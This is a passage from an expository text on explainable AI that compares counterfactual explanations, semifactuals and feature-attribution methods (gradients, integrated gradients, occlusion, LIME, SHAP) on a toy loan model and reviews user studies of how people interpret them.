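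Dividing by the median absolute deviation is a sensible first choice, but it would fail on the loan table. Four of the six applicants owe the median debt of 10, so the median absolute deviation of debt is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens with any feature that has one value in more than half of the cases, as past defaults would if most applicants had none.

Another approach sets the distances by how hard people find each change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that a designer's idea of effort may differ from a user's. Drawing on a two-day study in which 41 people faced credit application scenarios, it argues for fitting the distances to the individual.

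That makes sense for giving advice, but less sense for explaining the model. B can't undo a past default, so "have no default" is useless as advice. Yet it is the only one of the three counterfactuals that shows users that the model uses the record.

### Measures of quality and what people think of them

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by four properties:

- *Validity*: the model really gives *x′* the desired output.
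- *Proximity*: the distance between *x* and *x′*, often the sum of the absolute changes.
- *Sparsity*: the number of features that differ between *x* and *x′*.
- *Plausibility*: how far *x′* resembles cases that could exist, measured for instance by its average distance to the five nearest training cases.

A contrasting example can change the output and stay very close to the original, yet teach the user little about where the boundary is. This is most obvious with images. The smallest change that makes a neural network relabel a picture may be too faint for anyone to see, which leaves the user with two apparently identical pictures. Researchers who attack image classifiers search for such changes deliberately, using much the same calculation as the one that finds contrasts.

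People don't seem to favour the smallest change when they make counterfactuals themselves. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, gave 42 students handwritten digits that a neural network had misread and asked them to edit each one so that the program would label it correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest changes needed, but even these students changed the images more than a standard minimal-edit algorithm did. The students' digits were also closer to prototypes of the correct class. A pilot with five people and QuickDraw drawings gave similar results.

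Delaney and colleagues infer that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble prototypes. But the students' task was to help the program, and the safest way to do that is to draw a very clear 5. A clear 5 shows what the network recognizes easily, much as the training drawings of avocados did in the QuickDraw study by Cai and colleagues. It doesn't show how badly drawn a 5 can be before the network misclassifies it.

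Some evidence also favours small changes. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 finding by Kuhl and colleagues that people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares people's ratings of counterfactuals with seven computed measures, including proximity, sparsity and distance to the training data. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. For each counterfactual, they judged whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these five answers for the comparison.

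Of the seven measures, only the trust score correlated significantly with the ratings overall. It compares the counterfactual's distance to training cases of its new class with its distance to those of the nearest other class. Its correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Liedeker and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings from every combination of the measures. On average, the models did worse than guessing the mean rating every time.

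Some correlations within single datasets were larger, with absolute values from 0.38 to 0.64 for mushrooms. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted few, small changes for mushrooms and more extensive ones for obesity. But their printed rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so the preferences would be the opposite unless they reversed the scores before the analysis.

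The weak overall result is probably sound, but it supports only limited conclusions. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. All the counterfactuals were valid and came from one method, which already steers towards prototypes, so there may have been few really bad ones to rate. A measure that fails to predict satisfaction might also still predict how much people learn about the boundary, which the study did not test.

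People's own ratings of a counterfactual's qualities seem to predict their satisfaction better. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that feasibility and trust were the main predictors among about 200 respondents. Feasibility matters more for advice than for understanding a model.

### Real pairs, ranges and semifactuals

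An interface can show the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the most similar real case with a different output, instead of an invented input. This case is certain to be plausible because it exists. Delaney and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in some domains, up to 30% of invented counterfactuals fall outside the range of realistic data.

The drawback is that a good match may not exist. With debt divided by 5, B's nearest unlike neighbour is A, who earns 10 more and has no default, so the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. E differs from B only in income, but the difference is 40, four times the increase B needs to change the output. A user who saw B and E would know that the boundary lies between incomes of 50 and 90.

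A range gives the user more information than a point. B could learn that the model approves defaulters with an income of 60 to 80 and a debt of 0 to 10. Every applicant in that region passes, since even the worst combination, an income of 60 and a debt of 10, scores 0. VanNostrand and colleagues warn that some methods for computing such regions don't guarantee approval throughout the region, so an applicant could meet every condition and still be rejected. They used a method that does guarantee it, and in their trial with 252 people, ranges led to better understanding than points.

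A semifactual is a changed input that still receives the same output. For B, one semifactual is "even if you earned 59, the model would reject you". The counterfactual at 60 and the semifactual at 59 mark practically the same place on the boundary from opposite sides, but they may leave opposite impressions. "If only you earned 60" draws attention to income as the cause, while "even if you earned 59" suggests that income matters less than one thought. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) cites psychological research in which semifactuals weakened people's belief in a cause.

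Semifactuals are more natural after a good outcome, where they show how much worse an input could get without changing the outcome. A's debt could rise by 20, from 10 to 30, before the model would reject A. E's could rise by only 10, although E's score is 30 and A's is 20. A user who sees the scores can work out that each extra unit of debt lowers A's score by one point and E's by three.

Most methods look for the largest change to one feature that doesn't change the output, keeping the other features close to their original values. Aryal and Keane argue that this doesn't explain why such a large change has no effect on the output. In their example, Mark has borrowed $20,000 and learns that the bank would have lent him even $65,000. Their method adds the reason, which is his fair credit score.

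The method finds the reason by raising the loan amount in steps and computing each feature's contribution to the decision at each step. As the loan grows, its contribution to approval falls. The method then selects the other feature whose contribution rises most, even though that feature's value never changes.

In a user study, 15 people each saw 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two semifactuals, one with a reason and one without. They chose the version with the reason 69% of the time for accepted loans and 80% for rejected ones. In a second study, another 15 people compared semifactuals that the method rated good or bad, with no reasons given, and preferred the good ones 69% and 81% of the time.

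Both samples are tiny, though each person made many choices. In the first study, nobody saw a version with an empty reason, so people may just like sentences with "as" in them. In the second, the good semifactuals also had more extreme values, which alone could explain the preference. Participants did not predict outputs in either study.

The added reason could also distract from the loan rule. For E, it might be "even if your debt doubled, the model would approve you, as you have a high income". That is correct, but it includes the high income that keeps E approved and omits the default that limits how much E can borrow. Without the default, E's debt could rise to 60.

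### What one boundary point leaves out

Suppose the interface shows B only that an income of 60 would have led to an approval. This gives B one point on the boundary line for defaulters but not the line's slope, so B can't tell how much more income an extra unit of debt would require.

The counterfactual also leaves debt and the default unchanged, and a user may conclude that those factors don't matter. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students did not change race. The network used race for everyone, but a white student would not have learned this from their own counterfactual.

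Users also learn little about distant inputs from one point. B needs 10 more in income and F needs 60 more, but a user who has seen only B's figure might expect the same of F, who has also defaulted.

Several counterfactuals for the same person can help a great deal. B can reach the boundary by earning 10 more or owing 3.33 less, so for B a unit of debt is worth three units of income. D, who has a clear record, can reach it by earning 5 more or owing 5 less, so for D a unit of debt is worth one unit of income. These four counterfactuals rule out every flat charge, because under a flat charge a unit of debt would be worth one unit of income for B too. Unlike the six rows of the original table, they don't require the user to see the scores.

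The user still has to compare the right pairs, and the loan model is unusually simple. Its boundary is straight for each kind of applicant, so if two applicants of the same kind get the same decision, any applicant of that kind who falls between them gets it too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows a boundary from a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees. In that example, working more hours turns a rejection into an approval, and working still more turns it back into a rejection.

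### What users read into counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues describe a bank that rejects an applicant and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She starts saving and expects to reach that balance in two years. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, or that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but she assumes both. It also doesn't guarantee that the advice applies to people much like her, which she may assume too.

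The loan model meets the first of these assumptions, since more income never lowers the score. But the nearest counterfactual lies right on the boundary, so the smallest sufficient change is risky advice: almost any shortfall would lead to another rejection. If B's income rises to 60 but the debt also rises from 10 to 11, the score is −3 and the model rejects B again. To be safe with a debt of up to 12, B would need an income of 66.

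Experiments confirm that people read too much into counterfactuals. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people in total. After seeing counterfactuals for an AI system's predictions, people were more likely to believe that the features it used were causes in the real world. For example, a user of a loan model might come to think that a higher income makes people repay, when the model may only have picked up a correlation. Reminding people that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect.

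Mistakes about the model itself matter more for global understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. The participants judged statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. For counterfactuals, 53% correctly judged a statement about the explanation's content. Only 39% recognised that it didn't reveal how important the changed features were, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers.

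Although low, 39% was the best result of the four. The participants did worse at recognising the limits of feature importance scores and of a decision surface, a chart of the model's output for every combination of two features. However, 85% correctly judged what the decision surface showed. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the statements differed between explanations, but people may well find a boundary easier to read when it is drawn. For the loan model, a chart of income against debt with one line for each kind of record would show the whole rule.

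Three of the same researchers later interviewed nine people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw three kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) report in *Explanation Navigator* that the interviewees generally understood the explanations, but when they wanted to know something the explanations didn't cover, they often made plausible assumptions.

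Giving the interviewees further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct such mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users why an explanation can't support their conclusion before offering another one. In a test with 316 people, it significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The test covered feature importance and charts of how the output varies with one feature, but not counterfactuals.

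Günther and colleagues propose stating a counterfactual's limits in the explanation itself. Their example card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a rejected applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that saving more would also work, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that housing makes no difference but a new job might. A similar card for B could say that an income of 60 is enough with a debt of 10, and that each additional unit of debt requires three more units of income.

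## How feature saliency scores the parts of an input

A counterfactual for applicant B mentions only the features that change and leaves the user to guess about the rest, while feature saliency gives every feature a number. Numbers from different methods look similar but can measure quite different things. Some methods compute the slope of the model's output, some hide or alter parts of the input, and some divide up the difference between two outputs. On the loan model, these methods score B's debt anywhere from −30 to about +3, all correctly calculated.

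### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed, written ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ for feature *j*. One more unit of debt lowers A's score by 1 and B's by 3, so the gradient with respect to debt is −1 for A and −3 for B. The gradient with respect to income is 1 for both. A past default is either there or not, so it can't change slightly and has no gradient.

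A user who saw both debt gradients would know most of the loan rule. But a saliency display normally covers one input at a time. From B's gradient alone, the user would learn that each unit of debt subtracts three points, and could easily assume that this is true for everyone.

A gradient shows only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can make an important feature look irrelevant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Taking the gradient of the loan decision instead of the score causes the same problem, because a tiny change in debt changes almost no decisions.

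Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline, a reference input *r* that stands for the absence of the features. It follows a straight line from *r* to *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*r* + *α*(*x* − *r*))/∂*x*ⱼ d*α*

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

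The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of −10 means that the feature accounts for a 10-point decrease from the baseline's output. The meaning therefore depends on the baseline. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black image, and they advise developers to check that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero.

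Some methods for neural networks, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, use their own rules to send the output score backwards through the layers. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different feature scores for two networks that have identical outputs for every possible input. This is a drawback for anyone studying a model's global behaviour, because that behaviour is the same for both networks.

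### Hiding or changing parts of the input

Occlusion is the erase-and-compare method that Mueller and colleagues regard as a form of contrast:

scoreⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with part *j* replaced)

Replacing B's income with zero gives a score of 50 for income, replacing the debt with zero gives −30 for debt, and replacing the default with a clear record gives −20 for the default. Each score shows the effect of removing one feature while keeping the others.

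These three scores add up to 0, but replacing all the features at once lowers the score from −10 to −30, a difference of 20. The discrepancy comes from the 20 extra points that B loses because debt counts three times. Replacing either the debt or the default removes this loss, so occlusion counts it in both features' scores.

Another difficulty is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Few loan applicants, for example, have no income. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point about pictures with altered pixels, where the network's output may fall only because its training data contained no such pictures.

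LIME, the method that Hase and Bansal tested, changes several features at once. It makes many altered copies *z* of the input, obtains the model's output for each, and finds the linear formula that fits those outputs best:

min over *w*:  Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *w*₀ − Σ *w*ⱼ*z*ⱼ)² + a penalty for large weights

The factor *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and the weights *w*ⱼ are the saliency scores. Each score is roughly an average slope over the neighbourhood the designer chose. Leaving the penalty aside, if every copy of B keeps the default, the weight for debt is −3, the same as the gradient. If half the copies have a clear record and all count equally, the weight is −2, even though the slope for any single applicant is either −1 or −3.

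### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies them to features. One starts from a baseline and changes its features to the input's values one after another, noting how far each change moves the output. The effect of a change can depend on what has already changed, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. In the notation of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the value for feature *j* out of *d* features is

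Φⱼ = Σ over *J* of [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × (*v*(*J* ∪ *j*) − *v*(*J*))

Here *J* runs over every set of features other than *j*, and *v*(*J*) is the model's output when the features in *J* have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *J* change before *j* does.

We can explain B's score using C as the baseline. C has an income of 40, a debt of 5 and a clear record, and scores 5. Raising the income to 50 adds 10 regardless of the order in which the inputs are changed, so income receives +10. The effects of the other two changes depend on which is made first.

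| Order | Debt goes from 5 to 10 | Default added |
|---|---|---|
| Debt before default | −5 | −20 |
| Default before debt | −15 | −10 |
| Average | −10 | −15 |

If the debt rises before the default, the extra 5 counts once, a change of −5, and the default then triples a debt of 10, a change of −20. If the default comes first, it triples a debt of only 5, a change of −10, and the extra 5 then counts three times, a change of −15. Each sequence occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the Shapley values are the simple averages of these changes, −10 for debt and −15 for the default. With the +10 for income, they sum to −15, the difference between B's −10 and C's 5.

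With A as the baseline, replacing A's income of 60 with 50 lowers the score by 10. A and B both owe 10, so replacing the debt doesn't change the score, whatever the order of the replacements. Adding the default triples the debt of 10, which lowers the score by 20. The values are therefore −10 for income, 0 for debt and −20 for the default, and they sum to −30, which is B's score minus A's.

The zero means only that A and B have the same debt, so debt can't explain why their scores differ. A user could easily take it to mean that B's debt doesn't matter, even though lowering that debt by 3.33 would get B approved. The −20 for the default also depends on debt. The default lowers B's score by 20 points because B owes 10, and it would have no effect if B owed nothing, but debt's share of this effect is counted under the default.

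A model with a flat 20-point penalty would give the same list from A to B: −10 for income, 0 for debt and −20 for the default. With C as the baseline, the flat penalty would give +10, −5 and −20 instead of +10, −10 and −15. However, the user would notice this difference only by working out what the flat penalty implies.

Most SHAP programs use a whole dataset as the baseline and average the results. With the six applicants in the loan table as the baseline, B's debt receives about *+3.3*, which makes the debt look helpful. The score is positive because B owes 10 less than F, which is worth 30 points to B and outweighs the −10 from the comparison with C.

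### Why methods disagree about one output

| Method applied to B | Income | Debt | Past default | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −3 | none | not meaningful |
| Occlusion with zeros and a clear record | 50 | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| Shapley, baseline of zeros and a clear record | 50 | −20 | −10 | 20 |
| Shapley, baseline A | −10 | 0 | −20 | −30 |
| Shapley, baseline C | 10 | −10 | −15 | −15 |
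| Shapley, all six applicants as baseline | −0.8 | 3.3 | −9.2 | −6.7 |

These rows measure different things about the same output. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of debt, occlusion gives the effect of removing the debt, and a Shapley value gives the debt's share of the gap between B's output and somebody else's. A display that labels all of them "importance" hides these differences.

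*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces such disagreements to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to take from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and, for methods that work backwards through a network, how to pass the score from layer to layer. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

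SHAP scores can depend on how missing features are filled in. SHAP can use values from any other applicants, or only from applicants who share the known features. Both approaches give the same scores when the features are independent of each other. If most defaulters lived in one district, the second approach could give the district a score even though the loan formula never uses it, because knowing the district would help to predict the model's output.

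Changing the path can also change the scores, even with the same baseline. For the loan model, integrated gradients (treating the default as a number between 0 and 1) give the same values as the Shapley method from both A and C. The two methods differ on the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The baseline is 0 for both features, and the input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. On the straight line between them, *x*₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley method changes one feature at a time and credits whichever changes last, so each gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

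However, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the usual axioms, including completeness, tend to produce similar scores. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores are useful, because methods that share assumptions will also miss the same things. For example, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give B's debt a score of zero when A is the baseline.

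### Sanity checks with randomised models

A saliency map may look convincing even if it does not depend on the model. For example, a simple edge-detecting filter will outline the dog in any photograph of one, and a viewer could mistake that outline for what the network recognised.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. If a map barely changes, it can't be showing much about what the network learned. They also trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels and compared the maps in the same way.

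*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and the related method Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the network's weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that pass gradients back through the network unmodified do produce different maps when the weights are randomized.

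The verdict on guided backpropagation may have been too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps from plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and both looked different from the maps of a random network. Presumably a picture of a single object gives a method little else to highlight, whether or not the network is trained. So the result of the check depends on the images as well as the method.

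Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between the maps as a sign that they show what the model responds to. But the test is easy to pass. Shapley values measured from A would pass, since giving the loan model random weights would change them, even though they are identical for the real rule and the flat charge.

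### Impossibility results

That coincidence is an instance of a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The theorem covers methods that are complete and also *linear*, meaning that if each feature contributes to the output separately, its score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns the use of such scores to infer how the output would respond to changes in one feature near the current input, for example whether raising that feature would raise the output.

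The proof relies on completeness, which makes the scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, and the baseline may be far from the input. Suppose a model's output rises with a feature near the input. One can change the model further away until the feature's score is −5, or any other number, while leaving its behaviour near the input the same. This works for any behaviour near the input, including an output that falls with the feature, so someone who sees only the −5 cannot tell the rising model from the falling one.

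Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test based on the scores. In the worst case, the chance of correctly recognising one behaviour plus the chance of correctly recognising the other cannot exceed 1, which is no better than a coin toss. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, as B's +3.3 for debt illustrates, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. They quote a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect.

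The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to contain ones bent in this way. For a purely linear model, all the common methods recover the behaviour exactly. To test whether the methods also fail on models that occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images.

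The images are a demanding test because each feature was a single pixel, and nobody reads a heat map pixel by pixel. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, and they make sense because a gradient describes the model's behaviour near the input, which is what the questions were about.

Günther and colleagues, some of whom later proposed the explanation cards, are similarly pessimistic about gradients and counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model might behave on other inputs that the output alone doesn't rule out. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is some smooth function. SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is some decision tree. Explanations for several inputs don't help. The explanations become informative once the user also knows that the model is simple, for instance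 that its slope changes slowly or that the tree is shallow.

In the loan model, B's gradient of −3 shows how B's score changes if the debt rises by a tiny amount. A user can use it to predict B's score at a debt of 15 only if they know that the slope stays the same.

### Proposed fixes

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly. To find out how B's score responds to debt, for example, one can run the model with debts of 9, 10 and 11 and get scores of −7, −10 and −13. This brute-force approach comes with a guarantee if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a small change to ten features matters, without false alarms. The approach also turns saliency back into a set of contrasts, and a person still has to choose which question to test.

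Günther and colleagues would keep the scores but add information about how stable the model is around the input. For B, the display could show that each unit of debt lowers the score by three points at any level of debt, as long as the default stays on record. This gives the user half of the loan rule, and they would need a similar statement about someone with a clear record to learn the other half.

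A different problem appears when developers average saliency over many inputs to rank the features of a whole model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning free of ties. Two features that carry nearly the same information can stand in for each other, so retraining with different random numbers can produce equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that always puts the same feature first would be wrong about one of these models.

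In their example, a lender's model might have income as its most important feature in half of the retrained versions and debt-to-income ratio in the other half. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They address it by averaging each feature's SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the order isn't settled. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data. But a bank that runs one model needs to know what that model does, and averaging it with at least 24 others could obscure that.

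### What people learn from saliency maps

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can predict a model better with saliency than without it. The participants were 64 people with a technical background, and the model was a neural network that detects objects in photographs. For each of 14 new pictures, participants predicted whether the network would detect a particular object, which was a cat in half of the trials and a horse in the other half.

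Beside each new picture, participants saw 12 similar pictures from the network's training set. The network had classified six of these correctly, missed the animal in three, and wrongly detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw LRP heat maps for these examples. Nobody saw a map for the new picture, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1% (*p* = 0.045). Over 14 pictures, the gain is less than one extra correct answer per person. Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference, and neither the maps nor the scores made people more confident.

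Even 60.7% is below the 71% that a participant would have scored by always answering "yes", since the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four. People did well on the pictures that the network got right (79.4%) but worse than chance on false detections (46.9%) and misses (36.7%). They expected the network to be right about two thirds of the time, but it was right on 43% of these deliberately mixed pictures.

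The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were ones a map could highlight, such as legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. They mentioned background and colour less often with maps.

Alqaraawi and colleagues give several reasons why noticing the legs didn't help much with prediction. A map shows that the legs mattered in one picture, but not how far the network's score would fall without them, or whether they would matter from another angle. It also can't show the effect of lighting or contrast, which affect the whole picture. When the network misses an animal, the map is nearly empty because there was little evidence to highlight. All these reasons concern inferring global behaviour from single cases, which the study suggests people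 can't do from a dozen heat maps. The study covered only one network, one saliency method and two kinds of animal.

### Whether a more faithful explanation helps

Alqaraawi and colleagues could not check how faithful their heat maps were, so unfaithful maps might explain the poor predictions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness directly. They used jagged curves instead of pictures, because people can often do well on pictures by recognising what is in them. Each curve had a peak or valley added somewhere, covering 15% of its length, and a simulated AI sorted the curves into two classes by which of the two had been added. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made the relevant one hard to find without help.

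A heat map marked part of each curve as relevant, and the 200 participants were split into four groups that differed only in the heat map's position. The marked area overlapped the truly relevant stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's class for 20 more with the heat maps but without feedback.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Mean accuracy | People who could state the rule |
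|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, but with only four levels tested, a steady decline that stops near chance would produce much the same results.

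The averages hide a split among participants. With fully faithful maps, 23 of the 51 predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, while many others scored close to chance. In the two groups with the least faithful maps, nobody got above 75%. Even a faithful map only shows users where to look, so they still have to work out which features there matter. When asked for the AI's rule, some participants described only the coloured areas and seem never to have looked at the shape of the curve underneath.

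Of the 23 good predictors, 11 could not state the rule. In the group with the least faithful maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did barely better than chance. The study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether a poor map is worse than none. The rule was far simpler than those of most real models, which makes the failures among people with fully faithful maps more striking.

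### How users reason with attributions

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), by the team that compared rules with weights, examines how people use a list of scores. The team first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output from five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Some students saw signed scores, shown as bars pointing towards one class or the other. Some saw only how important each feature was, without a direction, and some saw no scores.

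Without scores, the students picked a few features that seemed to matter and compared each new wine with ones they remembered. With signed scores, they all added up the bars and chose the class with the larger total. With unsigned scores, some students guessed the signs and added up the bars, some recalled wines with similar values on the most important features, and some mistakenly looked for patterns in the importance bars while ignoring the wine's actual values.

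CoAX turns each strategy into a small computer model of a person. The remembered cases *x′* count according to their similarity to the new case *x*,

*S*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−*α* *d*(*x*, *x′*) + *A*),  *A* = −*λ* ln(Δ*t*)

where *d* is the distance between the cases and Δ*t* the time since the person saw *x′*, so older memories count for less. The predicted class is the one with the greater total similarity. For the adding strategy, the program sums the signed scores and converts the total into a probability.

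Bin Rawshan and colleagues then collected predictions from 335 people on three datasets.

| Share of outputs predicted correctly | Income data | Forest data | Wine data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores in view | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Trained with signed scores, now hidden | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Never saw scores | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The top row mostly measures people's ability to add, because SHAP scores sum to the gap between the output and the baseline. Anyone who adds the bars can recover the output without knowing anything about forests. Hase and Bansal kept explanations out of their test cases for a similar reason. The middle row is a better measure of people's mental models, and its results are much less encouraging. The paper reports that learning generally lasted, but on the forest data, people who had trained with scores did slightly worse than those who had never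 seen any.

When CoAX was fitted to each person's answers, adding up the signed scores was the best-fitting strategy for everyone whose answers didn't look random, while the scores were in view. Once the scores disappeared, only 32% to 65% of people, depending on the dataset, still seemed to add them up from memory. The rest seemed to go back to comparing cases on a few features, as if they had never seen an explanation.

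CoAX assigned higher probability to people's actual answers than standard machine-learning models did. However, for people who saw signed scores, a small neural network fitted better on a measure that penalises extra parameters (21.3 against CoAX's 25.7, where lower is better). The strategies are a plausible account of how people reason, but the answers alone can't confirm that people use them.

Users of the loan model would make wrong predictions if they added up Shapley values from memory. Suppose a user studies B's Shapley values with A as the baseline and remembers that a default lowered the score by 20. They then see the applicant from the forward simulation example, who has an income of 80, a debt of 20 and a past default. Adding up from A's score and counting the extra debt once, they predict 10 instead of −10, the same mistake that a user who believes in the flat charge would make.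 The prediction is wrong because a feature's score can change from one input to the next even when the baseline stays the same. For this applicant, the Shapley values are +20 for income, −20 for debt and −30 for the default.

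## Building an overall picture from explanations of single cases

Saliency scores, counterfactuals and nearest neighbours usually explain one output at a time, so getting a picture of the model's overall behaviour means combining them. A program can select, average, plot or group the explanations, or users can read them one by one and draw their own conclusions. A program can process far more cases than a person can, but every way of combining explanations discards some information. In the loan model, the tripled weight of debt is often lost.

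### Choosing cases that cover the important features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, also proposed a way to choose explanations for a user who has time for only a few. Their method, the *submodular pick*, first computes a LIME explanation for every case. This gives a table *W* with one row per case and one column per feature. The importance of feature *j* is

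*I*ⱼ = √(Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ|)

where the sum runs over all cases *i*, so a feature that matters in many cases ranks high. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations. The program adds whichever case raises coverage most, then repeats until it has used up the user's budget. This procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

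Suppose a classifier labels a post as atheist because of the words "posting" and "host". A second post explained by the same two words adds no coverage, so the program looks for a post whose explanation contains different words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with two classifiers that sort texts into Christian and atheist. One was trained on raw newsgroup posts and relied partly on headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of new posts from the same source but on only 57.3% of web pages about religion. The other was trained on cleaned posts and was right on 88.6% of the new posts and 69.0% of the web pages. Online workers inspected six posts with both classifiers' explanations and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% chose correctly when the posts were picked at random. The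 share was higher when the submodular pick selected the posts.

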